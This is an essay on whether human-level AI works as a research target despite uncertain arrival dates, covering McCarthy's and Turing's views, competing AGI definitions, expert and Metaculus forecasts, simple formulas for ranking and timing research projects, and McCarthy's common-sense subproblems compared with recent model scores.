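# Is human-level AI a useful research target if nobody can forecast when it will arrive?

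## What does it mean to aim research at human-level AI?

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do, or learn to do, the range of intellectual tasks that people can. Computer scientists have aimed for it since the late 1940s. John McCarthy, the American researcher who named the field in the 1950s, thought it should remain the goal even though nobody could say when it would be reached. In *From here to human-level AI*, McCarthy (2007) was sure that people would get there, but thought they almost certainly still lacked some of the necessary ideas, and nobody can predict when those ideas will come. He guessed "maybe five years, maybe five hundred years", though he leaned towards this century. In a short manifesto two years earlier, he had argued that people doing basic research in AI should measure their work by how far it advances human-level AI.

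McCarthy had already given the same two numbers in the slides of a talk (McCarthy, 2004). He also said there that more of the same (computers a thousand times faster, more hand-written facts, bigger neural networks) would not be enough. Bigger neural networks have since taken AI a good deal further than that would suggest, so a reader in 2026 may well doubt this premise. But his position on the goal depends only on the date being unknown, for whatever reason.

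A lot of good work fails this standard. McCarthy doubted in 2004 that much of the research aimed at quick commercial payoff lay on any path to human-level AI, and noted that the researchers didn't claim it did. He objected instead to people redefining AI to fit what they could already build. McCarthy (1998), in *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI*, wrote that taking such redefinitions seriously slows progress, "especially by students". The usual redefinition leaves part of the job to a human. An astronomer working out a comet's orbit decides to ignore the gas coming off it before applying the theory. Most AI programs of the time likewise relied on a person to decide which facts mattered, which a human-level system would have to do itself.

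Nilsson, another pioneer of the field, saw the same gap in how AI techniques were being used. In his lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, Nilsson (2008) lists some two dozen techniques, from neural networks to statistical grammars, and notes that people were using them to solve problems in genomics, medicine and business while doing little work towards human-level AI. McCarthy addressed his standard to basic researchers, so applied work, such as detecting card fraud for a bank, is not bad for ignoring it.

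### Targets and forecasts

A research target is an end state that people use to choose and judge research, whether or not they can predict when it will be reached. A forecast gives a date for an outcome, or the odds that it will happen by a certain date. People can easily have one without the other. For example, OpenAI's 2018 charter commits the company to trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a later name for nearly the same goal as human-level AI, but its opening lines state that "the timeline to AGI remains uncertain".

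Research projects can be ranked by how close they would bring us to human-level AI, even if nobody knows how far away it is. Search programs often do something similar. A program searching a tree of possible moves can estimate how far each position is from the goal, or it can simply compare two positions and take the better one. McCarthy (2007), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, a primer for lay readers, gave his opinion that the comparison may be more useful. He was writing about software, but the point also applies to research. Someone choosing between two projects needs to know only which would leave less to do, not the whole distance that a forecaster would need.

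A puzzle-solving program can check whether it has reached the solution, and its programmers can test a comparison rule on thousands of puzzles with known answers. But researchers choosing between two theories of memory have no solved cases of human-level AI to test their judgement on.

The argument for working towards human-level AI without knowing when it will arrive is older than the term "artificial intelligence". In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing described the imitation game, now better known as the Turing test, in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He thought that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits would play well enough that an average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. He saw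 no harm in publishing this guess as long as he labelled it as one, since conjectures "suggest useful lines of research". He ended the paper by writing that "we can only see a short distance ahead", though he could see "plenty there that needs to be done".

Turing estimated that sixty people, each writing about a thousand digits of program a day as he did, could write the whole program by hand in fifty years if none of their work was discarded. Working every day, they would produce a little over 10⁹ digits. He wanted a faster method, so he proposed writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it. This divided the problem into writing the child program and teaching it, and neither task depended on his forecast of the year being right.

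Turing was much less sure where to start. Many people favoured chess, while others might give the machine the best sense organs that money could buy and teach it to understand and speak English. He said he did not know the right answer and recommended trying both. The target gave him problems to work on, but no order to take them in. In the late 1990s, McCarthy complained in *From Here to Human-Level AI*, an early web version of the 2007 paper, that Turing's article had not said what people would have to do to achieve the goal. That seems a little unfair, given Turing's proposal for a child program.

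### Two questions that sort the definitions

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, traces the term AGI to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and that could take over essentially any operation calling for human intelligence. Shane Legg, who did not know of Gubrud's paper, came up with the term again in 2001 for a book that Ben Goertzel was preparing. The book put more weight on learning: an AGI should be able to learn to solve problems that it did not know about when it was created.

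Definitions have multiplied since. Two questions sort most of them, and Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) use these questions to build a grid in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. The first is whether the system must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them. The second is which tasks count: anything at all, anything important, anything people can do, or only the important part of what people can do.

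The most down-to-earth answer is Nilsson's 2005 proposal to replace the Turing test with an "employment test", which Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes at length. To pass, AI programs would have to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and researchers would measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably. His examples, from an American job listing, included paralegal, computer programmer, marriage counsellor, dishwasher and roofer's helper. He expected colleagues to object that this was far too difficult, and his reply was "Just what do you think human-level AI means?" MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013), a post from an AI research nonprofit, points out that he relaxed one condition further on. Machines must be able to do the jobs, but employers need not have actually automated them, since many of today's jobs will disappear anyway, as making buggy whips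 did.

The employment test measures whether machines can do paid jobs, not whether they can learn them. MIRI imagines giving machines a vocational exam for each job on a long list, but admits that this is a bit unfair, because probably no single person could pass them all. People look general when judged by their ability to learn, since most of us could pick up a fair number of those jobs with training. The test also allows a thousand separate programs, one for each job, to push the fraction of jobs machines can do close to 100 per cent with nothing general among them. Nilsson did not want that outcome. He argued for general-purpose systems that people could teach, and used the fraction of jobs to gauge their progress.

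OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This falls in the same corner of the grid as the employment test, but it requires machines to beat people with a high degree of autonomy, where Nilsson asked only for acceptable work. However, they have to do so only for most economically valuable work, not all of it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of attempts to predict AGI, objects that the definition leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means. If office work made up most of the value in an economy, a system could meet the definition without being able to do the job of Nilsson's dishwasher. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) restated OpenAI's mission in April 2026, including AGI, but did not define the term.

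Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI in *A Definition of AGI* as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten areas of mental ability, drawn from the theory behind modern intelligence tests. They exclude physical skills, such as a dishwasher's, and specialist job knowledge, such as a paralegal's. The definition includes no economic criterion, and they call this human-level AI as opposed to "economy-level AI".

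Goldfeder and colleagues discuss two more definitions, which are at the extremes. In 2007, Legg and Marcus Hutter measured intelligence by an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, including every environment a computer could in principle simulate. In 2019, François Chollet measured it by how efficiently a system learns new skills, adjusting for what it knew at the start and how much experience it had.

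| Definition | Do or learn? | Which tasks count? |
|---|---|---|
| McCarthy | Do | Solving problems and achieving goals in the world as well as people |
| Nilsson's employment test | Do, acceptably | Jobs that people hold |
| OpenAI's charter | Do, better than people | Most economically valuable work |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Do | Mental abilities of a well-educated adult |
| Goertzel's book | Do and learn | Complex problems in a variety of contexts |
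| Chollet | Learn | A stated range of tasks, with human abilities as the reference |
| Legg and Hutter | Do | Goals in any computable environment |

The distinction between doing and learning is less clear than the table suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues and Burnell and colleagues each include the ability to take in new information among the ten abilities they test, so a system that could not learn would fall short on both. McCarthy's 2004 slides require a human-level system to revise its own concepts when experience contradicts them, without human help. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, also distinguishes AI that can match a person regardless of cost from AI that can replace a person at the same cost. None of the definitions in the table includes a cost limit, so a system might satisfy any of them years before anyone could afford to run it widely.

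### What the target has to deliver

When McCarthy recommends human-level AI as a target, he is relying on several claims that could be true or false separately.

Aiming research at human-level AI partly means working on narrower problems that researchers think they must solve first. They identify these problems by starting from the goal and looking for what is missing. McCarthy asked in his slides, "what can humans do that humans can't make computers do?", and answered with lists in which common-sense knowledge and reasoning are prominent. If engineers build human-level AI without solving the problems on such a list, the target will have led researchers to work on the wrong things.

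Ranking the subproblems is harder. Turing had two promising places to begin and could not choose between them. McCarthy was bolder. In doubting short-term applied research, he ranked one kind of work above another by its relevance to the goal. Such a ranking helps only if researchers can judge relevance at least somewhat better than chance before the results come in.

The remaining claim is that the target lets people recognise progress once they have made it. In practice, researchers mostly do this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems. An explicit definition helps. Hendrycks and colleagues turned theirs into a scale on which 100 per cent is AGI, and gave GPT-4 (2023) 27 per cent and GPT-5 (2025) 57 per cent. Both models scored zero on storing new long-term memories, so the scores also revealed a subproblem. It is harder to say whether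 a gain of thirty points on such a scale covers thirty per cent of the distance to human-level AI. In his 2008 slides, Nilsson listed successes such as game playing, speech recognition and expert diagnosis, then asked, without answering, whether some combination of all these skills would add up to human-level AI.

Critics of the goal hold it to much the same standard. Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with a target built around fast adaptation and specialised, superhuman skill, and they say any such goal should lead to clear subgoals and strategies and have a clear metric. They think definitions based on learning provide a better metric, because researchers can time how fast a system learns a new task, whereas definitions based on what a system can do require ever more benchmarks.

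The main counterclaim is that a single distant goal makes research choices worse. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that the term "AGI" hides deep disagreement about what researchers are after, and that vague aims make it easier to pass off weak results and high benchmark scores as progress. They want the field to pursue many specific scientific, engineering and social goals instead of a single goal meant to orient everyone's work.

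## Which research decisions depend on an arrival date?

McCarthy thought nobody could reliably predict when human-level AI would arrive, but some research plans still need a date. A team that wants a safety test ready before the first human-level system exists has to consider when that will be. A team trying to give AI systems long-term memory, because human-level AI seems to need it, may be able to ignore the date. This difference matters mainly because forecasters' estimates are decades apart.

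### How far apart are the forecasts?

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. Respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a higher bar than human-level AI, which only has to match people. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, which gave a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and 50 per cent by 2047.

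A smaller group forecast when machines would be able to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast was 2116, which is 69 years later than the forecast for tasks. The two should have been close, because occupations consist of tasks. Both earlier rounds of the survey show a similar gap.

| Year of survey | Even odds that machines can do every task better and more cheaply | Even odds that machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply |
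|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first round, in which the combined forecast of 352 respondents put the automation of all occupations 122 years away.

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap between the answers about occupations and those about tasks. People who answered about occupations first had to estimate when four particular jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, would be automated, and then name a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give later dates. Only the people who answered about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. A second framing effect is harder to explain. Half the respondents gave the year by which they thought the chance would reach 50 per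 cent, and the other half gave the chance by a stated year. For the question about tasks, the 50 per cent point was 17 years away by the first method and 34 years away by the second.

The forecasts also changed sharply between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 launched. The date for tasks moved 13 years earlier, and the date for occupations moved 48 years earlier. Over the previous six years, the date for tasks had moved by one year.

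The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a more recent survey, run from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel includes AI scientists, economists, and people from industry and policy. Panellists estimated the chance that more than half of them would agree, before 2100, that AGI existed. To qualify, a commercially available system would have to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It could cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median expert put the chance of such agreement at 80 per cent. Assuming it happens before 2100, the median year was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065.

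Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that scores its members' forecasts, give much earlier dates. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours reports in its review of forecasts, *Shrinking AGI timelines*, that in February 2026 they gave a 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50 per cent chance by 2033. In 2020 their median forecast was 50 years away. Both 2026 dates were two years later than those given a year before, so the forecasts have not moved steadily in one direction.

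A single year also doesn't show how unsure each forecaster is. Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting advanced AI soon, thinks 2028 is the most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. But he gives only a 27 per cent chance that it will arrive by then, and about a 10 per cent chance that it will arrive after 2050. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses this example to argue that people should plan around the whole spread of dates. His own spread is even wider. He gives a 50 per cent chance that AI will transform the world by 2038, and his 80 per cent range runs from 3 to 100 years away.

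### How well have such forecasts done?

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) collected 95 predictions of human-level AI and found that people most often placed it 15 to 25 years ahead. It also concluded that experts' predictions looked no different from anyone else's. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) repeated this conclusion and added case studies. One was the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which McCarthy helped to write. The paper judged that the proposal would have seemed the most reliable estimate available at the time, yet it was wildly inaccurate. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and outsider whom AI researchers had much less reason to trust, did far better.

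The finding about experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had used a column about how each person arrived at the prediction, in which one option was "expert authority". As a result, some people, including Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks, appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, confirmed the error and attributed it to a misunderstanding of the data. Sarma and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, still quoted the original finding as evidence in 2026, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

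Armstrong then redid the comparison with better groups, and Grace published his figures. Among AGI researchers, 54 per cent of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 per cent among other AI researchers and 13 per cent among people outside both fields and futurism. So the groups probably differ, although there is little data for each one. Even after the correction, guesses of a couple of decades remain common, at least among AGI researchers.

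The surveys of AI researchers allow a better test, because they also asked about 32 narrower milestones, such as writing a high-school history essay. The writer Scott Alexander checked these forecasts in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*. The researchers who answered in 2016 did well, with six milestones coming earlier than their median forecast and six later. Those who answered in 2022 did badly, with nine milestones coming earlier than they expected and none later. They expected AI to become good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, but it had already reached that level in 2019. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and met five more milestones that they had placed four to ten years away.

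Alexander suspects that the 2016 group was partly lucky. If researchers always answer "about six years" for a task that sounds moderately hard, those asked six years before it happens will seem to have forecast it accurately. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical forecast date moved three years later. It would have moved six years if the researchers had just kept giving the same number of years from the present, and it would not have moved without new evidence if they had held firm views about dates.

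None of this directly tests a forecast of human-level AI. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasters have no track record on AGI, because it has not arrived (though some people now claim it has). They add that someone who forecasts short, well-defined questions accurately may still be bad at long, vague ones.

Forecasts that run only a few months ahead can at least be checked. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimates how long a software task can be, measured by the time it takes a human expert, before a model's success rate falls below 80 per cent. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its spring survey of the panel, the longest time horizon for any model was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast that it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model,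 almost matching the forecast with more than seven months to go. The experts had probably underestimated the pace of progress, but anyone using their forecast could find this out within weeks and adjust.

Forecasters seem to have some skill on questions like these. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The forecasts beat a simple statistical rule by an average of 1.25 points overall and 0.88 on the AI questions. This is a reason to take short-range AI forecasts fairly seriously, but it does little to show whether 2033 or 2050 is a better guess for human-level AI.

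### Work on the way to the target

Some research tries to supply something that human-level AI will need. A simple way to rank such projects is to score each one as

s × n / c

where s is the chance that the project succeeds, n is the chance that human-level AI needs what it would produce, and c is its cost. Take some invented numbers. A project on long-term memory has a 30 per cent chance of success, is 80 per cent likely to be needed, and costs £2 million. It scores 0.3 × 0.8 / 2 = 0.12. A project on a better method for playing board games has a 90 per cent chance of success but is only 10 per cent likely to be needed. It costs £1 million and scores 0.09. The memory project comes out ahead, and nobody had to say when human-level AI would arrive.

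The arrival date does not affect the score because human-level AI cannot arrive before the research it needs is done. If it arrives before anyone finishes the memory project, then either somebody else solved the problem or it did not need solving. To account for the first possibility, researchers should also multiply the score by the chance that nobody else would do the work in time. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, lists work that "was going to get done anyway" among the ways that effort is wasted.

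Beliefs about the arrival date can still influence estimates of n. Sarma and colleagues sort experts into several camps. Those who think current designs need only incremental improvement tend to expect AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Those who think it will take targeted new designs expect it in the mid-2030s or 2040s, and those who think it needs a completely new approach say the 2050s or later. Someone in the first camp will give most proposals for new designs a low n, but both that estimate and their date follow from their opinion about what is missing. A researcher who has already estimated n carefully gains little from adding a date, though other people's early forecasts might be a reason to check whether the estimate is too high.

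The formula needs accurate inputs, and the survey results suggest that researchers estimate s poorly. When Alexander compared the order in which the 2022 respondents expected AI to reach the milestones with the actual order, he found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2. They had expected AI to reach the milestone for the video game Angry Birds first, but it still had not done so. McCarthy hoped that comparing two positions would be easier than measuring the distance to the goal, but these researchers were poor at comparing too. However, most of them were answering quickly about tasks outside their specialism, and a scientist choosing between two projects in a familiar field may do better. The results also can't be used to estimate n, because nobody asked the respondents which milestones human-level AI would need.

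Projects that take different amounts of time can also be compared without an arrival date, using their lengths and a discount rate, which is how much less people value a result for each year they have to wait. Suppose that one project scores 0.10 and takes two years, while another scores 0.13 and takes ten. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, the first is worth 0.10 / 1.05², or about 0.091, and the second is worth 0.13 / 1.05¹⁰, or about 0.080, so the shorter project now ranks higher.

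Discounting like this makes sense if each result is useful as soon as it is ready, or if other work has to wait for it. If neither result would be used until human-level AI arrives, both become valuable at the same time and the discount cancels out. The order of work then depends on which problems have to be solved before others. Ord compares this to building a skyscraper, where each storey has to wait for the one below it. A long chain of research problems is a reason to start on the first one early, though he was unsure how many years' head start it would need.

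The most serious challenge is the option to wait. If AI will soon do much of the work on a project, starting today may waste money. At the same 5 per cent discount rate, a two-year delay pays off if it cuts the cost by more than about 9 per cent. In 2014, Ord thought that specific research on a distant risk might have less than a tenth of the value of the same work done later, partly because people would build tools that made it easier.

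Deciding whether to put off a project until AI can help requires a forecast of when some AI below human level will be able to help with that project. The time-horizon figures bear on that date much more directly than a survey about 2047 does. Waiting for human-level AI would be circular if the project is a subproblem that has to be solved before human-level AI can be built. The decision also depends on what else the wait would hold up. A self-contained programming job can probably wait a year, but it makes less sense to postpone an experiment if five other teams need its results to decide what to work on.

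Dates can also help people in this kind of research coordinate. Moore's law began as an observation about how fast the number of components on a chip was growing. Sarma and colleagues describe how the chip industry turned it into a shared schedule, so that companies could plan their investments around it. Chip makers could see each year whether they were keeping up, because they agreed on what they were counting. A date for human-level AI would be much harder to use in this way without a similarly agreed measure of progress.

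### Work that has to be ready first

A safety test for human-level AI loses much of its value if it is finished after the first such system is in use. The same goes for a plan to help people whose jobs it takes. For this kind of work, the date matters a great deal. If T is the arrival date, L is the date when the project will be complete, and v is what the project is worth if it is ready in time, then its expected value is

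v × P(T > L)

where P(T > L) is the chance that the target arrives after the project is complete. Ord reasons this way about writing a book to help people prepare for advanced AI. He reckons that such a book takes about five years to have a real impact, counting the time to plan, write and publish it and for people to read it. He sees about a 1 in 5 chance that AI will transform the world within those five years, so the project keeps 80 per cent of the value it would otherwise have. He had once thought there was no time left to write another book, and now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

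A wrong forecast can matter more when a team must choose between two projects. Suppose project A will be ready in 2029 and project B, which is more thorough, will be ready in 2033. If ready in time, A is worth 1 and B is worth 1.4.

| Forecast | Project A, ready in 2029 | Project B, ready in 2033 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, February 2026 | 1 × 0.75 = 0.75 | 1.4 × 0.50 = 0.70 | A |
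| Expert panel, spring 2026 | At most 1 | At least 1.4 × 0.75 = 1.05 | B |

Limits are enough for the second row because the experts gave a 25 per cent chance that AGI would arrive by 2039. The chance by 2033 cannot be higher, so B has at least a 75 per cent chance of being in time. Project A is worth at most 1, even if it is certain to be in time. The experts gave their dates on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100. Allowing for the 20 per cent chance that it does not would raise B's minimum value to about 1.12.

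The choice depends on the chance that AGI arrives between 2029 and 2033, given that it has not arrived by 2029, and not on the median year. Project B is worth 40 per cent more, so it is the better choice if that chance is below about 29 per cent (1 − 1/1.4). The chance is 33 per cent on the Metaculus figures and at most 25 per cent on the panel's. The team could therefore concentrate on those four years and skip most of the argument about when AGI will arrive.

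The team also has to decide what it means by "arrive". The two groups of forecasters were predicting different events, so both could be right. 80,000 Hours notes that the Metaculus definition includes general robotic skills but nothing about carrying out long projects or having new scientific insights. A system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs. The panel's definition leaves out physical work but covers every mainly non-physical occupation and has a cost limit. The panel's forecast fits better if the team is writing a safety test for AI that can do most office work, while a test for home robots might need a forecast closer to the Metaculus one. T should be the moment when the project stops being useful, whether or not anyone calls that AGI.

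If the team cannot tell which forecast fits, it can average them with equal weights. A is then worth at most 0.875 and B at least 0.875, so B is worth at least as much as A, but the difference may be close to zero. In that case, a small change in the guess about v matters as much as the choice of forecast.

The formula treats v as fixed, which is often wrong. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that how much people can help, and what would happen if they didn't, both vary with the arrival date. A safety test might be worth more if AI arrives early, when few other people have prepared. Suppose both projects would be worth twice as much if AGI arrived by 2033. On the Metaculus figures, A is now worth 2 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.50 = 1, while B stays at 0.70 because it is never ready in time to benefit. On the panel's figures, it is no longer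 clear which project is worth more. Even with no chance of AGI by 2029, A would be worth more than B if the chance by 2033 were above about 17 per cent, and we know from the panel's figures only that it is at most 25 per cent.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician then at Oxford, argues in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) that, all else being equal, people should prefer to work early and on risks that might come early. His reasons are that nobody knows when the risks will come, extra work has diminishing returns, and more people will probably join in later. In a summary of the paper, he adds that people may be investing too little in the possibility that AI comes soon, even if that is unlikely, because there will be no time to deal with it later.

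Ord had made the opposite case a year earlier for some kinds of work. He argued that people see distant problems badly, so research done decades ahead may address the wrong risk or the wrong part of it. He recommended spending the early years on things that would still be useful if plans changed, such as training, attracting more people, and working out which direction to take, and leaving more of the specific research until later. At the time, the median estimate for roughly human-level AI in a survey of 174 experts was 2040, and he treated the decades until then as time available to prepare. Anyone who now expects AI of that level within ten years has much less reason to put off the specific research.

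The two arguments are compatible if a field has enough people to do several things at once. In 2026 Ord recommended extra effort on early arrival, because people are least prepared for it, along with some projects that need five years or more. He guesses that if someone's best option would take five to ten years to pay off, the chance that AI comes first leaves it the best option about half the time. In an August 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, he again rejected blanket advice to work only on projects with a quick payoff. A funder can follow this by backing both A and B. A researcher who can do only one of them can reasonably choose the one that is short of people.

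*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* describes a model in which a single funder decides how much to spend each year on research and on influence, aiming to maximise the chance that AGI turns out well. A model like this can show how the best spending schedule changes with the arrival date, but the user has to supply the inputs, so it cannot make up for a poor forecast of that date.

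### Waiting for an event instead of a date

Governments and funders can avoid some of these calculations by deciding in advance what they will respond to. Defence planners work out how they would respond to an invasion without first agreeing on its probability, and Sarma and colleagues recommend treating AGI forecasts the same way. They divide policies into those that are worthwhile whenever AGI arrives and those that depend on the date. The first group includes technical expertise in government and the ability to test AI systems. The second includes strict near-term safety rules, which make sense only if AGI is close, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs, which makes sense only if it is not.

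They put support for AI research in the first group because research programmes take years to mature and are expensive to stop and restart every time a forecast changes. The first formula implies the same for work towards human-level AI, although their reason is a practical one about keeping people and equipment in place. They also want funders to pay for better ways of measuring AI's abilities, which would be useful on any timeline.

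For policies that do depend on timing, they suggest different signals for different fields. Security measures should respond to what AI systems have been shown to do, even before anyone sells them, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is already a concern. Help for workers can respond to job losses and wage changes. But watching for a signal is enough only if the response can be faster than the change. They admit that laws and retraining programmes take years to set up, so governments have to start on them before jobs are lost. A retraining programme therefore has a completion date, and the second formula applies to it.

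Sarma and colleagues give slightly inconsistent advice on choosing the signals. Early on, they ask for concrete triggers for rethinking long timelines, such as AI completing multi-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research. Later they warn against expecting a threshold to set off a response automatically. AI systems have already passed professional exams and reached top scores on tests meant to stay difficult for years, and none of these alone led to a dramatic change in policy. The two pieces of advice are compatible if a trigger commits people only to reviewing their plans, a modest commitment that they might keep.

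A forecast is also more useful if it is tied to a choice. Sarma and colleagues point out that knowing an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening does little to help a decision-maker judge whether a particular action would change that chance. They would rather ask forecasters how the date would move under different policies or levels of investment. A funder deciding whether to pay for project B could similarly ask how much sooner it would be ready with twice the money. If the answer were two years, the Metaculus figures imply that its chance of being in time would rise from 50 per cent to between 50 and 75 per cent. Project B would overtake project A once that chance passed about 54 per cent, but the funder would still have to decide whether the gain was worth the extra cost.

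## How does the target yield subproblems, and how good have the lists been?

Throughout *From Here to Human-Level AI*, McCarthy found subproblems by taking something that people do, asking why existing programs could not do it, and naming whatever was missing. He saw two routes to human-level AI. One was to copy the human mind, which psychologists and neurophysiologists did not yet understand well enough. The other, which produced his own list, was to study the problems anyone faces in getting things done in the world and write programs to solve them. He thought each route should eventually succeed, and saw the two as being in a race.

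### The barometer problem

McCarthy's main example is an exam question from an article in a physics journal. Students have to find the height of a building using a barometer. The examiner wants them to read it at the bottom and the top, then multiply the difference by about 11,000, because mercury is roughly that many times as dense as air. If the mercury stands 4.5 millimetres lower on the roof, the building is about 50 metres tall.

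But a student could also drop the barometer off the roof and time its fall, compare its shadow with the building's, lower it on a string and measure the string, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for the answer. Or they could ignore the barometer, count the storeys and allow ten feet for each. Only some of these answers require physics to grade, but a grader also needs to know that people can stand on roofs, and that a janitor might know the height and want a barometer. Nobody could write down all the relevant facts beforehand, because the next student may think of something new.

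McCarthy called this the common sense informatic situation. The known facts are incomplete, and nothing limits in advance which facts might matter. In a bounded informatic situation, a person has already set the limits, as the astronomer does by leaving out the comet's gas. McCarthy thought almost all experimental AI work up to then had dealt with bounded situations. His central claim was that the key to human-level AI is building systems that can cope with the common sense situation.

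People often turn an open-ended problem into a bounded one. A student asked about a barometer on a physics exam will assume that it is there to measure pressure, which leaves a problem with only a few quantities. McCarthy had no objection to a system doing this, as long as it chose the limits itself and could drop them if they turned out to be wrong. Much of his list consists of abilities a system would need to set and revise limits in this way.

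Current chatbots can suggest and grade answers to the barometer question, but this proves little because the story is an old joke copied all over the internet, and a model may have seen the answers in training. This problem, known as contamination, makes less familiar tasks better tests.

### McCarthy's list against current systems

McCarthy's summary has seven items, and he discusses heuristics separately. Most of the detailed scores below are for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, so newer models may do better.

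The first item is common-sense knowledge, especially of the effects of actions. Hendrycks and colleagues describe test questions such as what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete, and whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks for common sense. They do less well when the knowledge is not in words. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that the best models were only slightly better than chance at judging whether the events in a video were physically possible.

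McCarthy also wanted languages that could express whatever a person or robot can learn about the world, and he hoped to build them by extending formal logic. They would have to handle concepts without sharp edges. Nobody can say exactly which rocks belong to Mount Everest, for example, yet Hillary and Tenzing climbed it. Language models work in ordinary language, so their developers never had to finish the formal one. The models are less good at keeping new concepts of their own. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网, in *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, invents its own notation for an unfamiliar task but does not carry it over to later ones, as a mathematician would with a useful symbol.

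Elaboration tolerance is the ability to take in an extra fact without starting again. McCarthy's test case was a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. He discussed about 25 variations, including one in which a missionary can walk on water. Someone using a conventional program might have to rewrite it for each variation, while someone using a language model just types another sentence. This looks like one of the clearer successes on the list, but it is incomplete. Khoja and Hiscott mention an engineer who enlarged the grids in a set of visual logic puzzles without changing the logic. The models did much worse on the larger grids, though people would hardly notice the change.

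Nonmonotonic reasoning means drawing a sensible conclusion and then withdrawing it if new information undermines it. In ordinary logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion. McCarthy's method for getting round this, called circumscription, can be illustrated with two rules:

bird(x) ∧ ¬Ab(x) → flies(x)

penguin(x) → bird(x) ∧ Ab(x)

The first rule means that a bird flies unless it is abnormal (Ab), and the second that penguins are abnormal birds. The program assumes that as few things are abnormal as the facts allow. Given only that Tweety is a bird, it concludes that Tweety flies. Given the further fact that Tweety is a penguin, it has to count Tweety as abnormal and can no longer draw that conclusion.

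Models have recently become much better at revising their guesses. GPT-5 scored zero on a card-sorting test that required it to infer an unstated rule from feedback. ARC-AGI-3 is a harder test, in which a system must work out the goal and rules of unfamiliar game-like environments. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Within months, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, the software that controls a model's tools, memory and settings. An adapter that preserved Astra's reasoning from one request to the next raised its score to 99.9 per cent.

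McCarthy's 2004 slides illustrate "contexts as objects" with the name Holmes, which refers to a judge in a book on American legal history and a poet in a book on American literary history. To work out that the poet was the judge's father, a program has to treat the two contexts as things it can compare from outside. The nearest test among those of Hendrycks and colleagues is probably one about other people's beliefs, since a belief can also be treated as a context. For example, Mary picks up a closed can of mouldy crisps in a supermarket and walks to the till, and the model has to say whether she knows the crisps are mouldy. GPT-4 got no marks for questions of this kind and GPT-5 got full marks.

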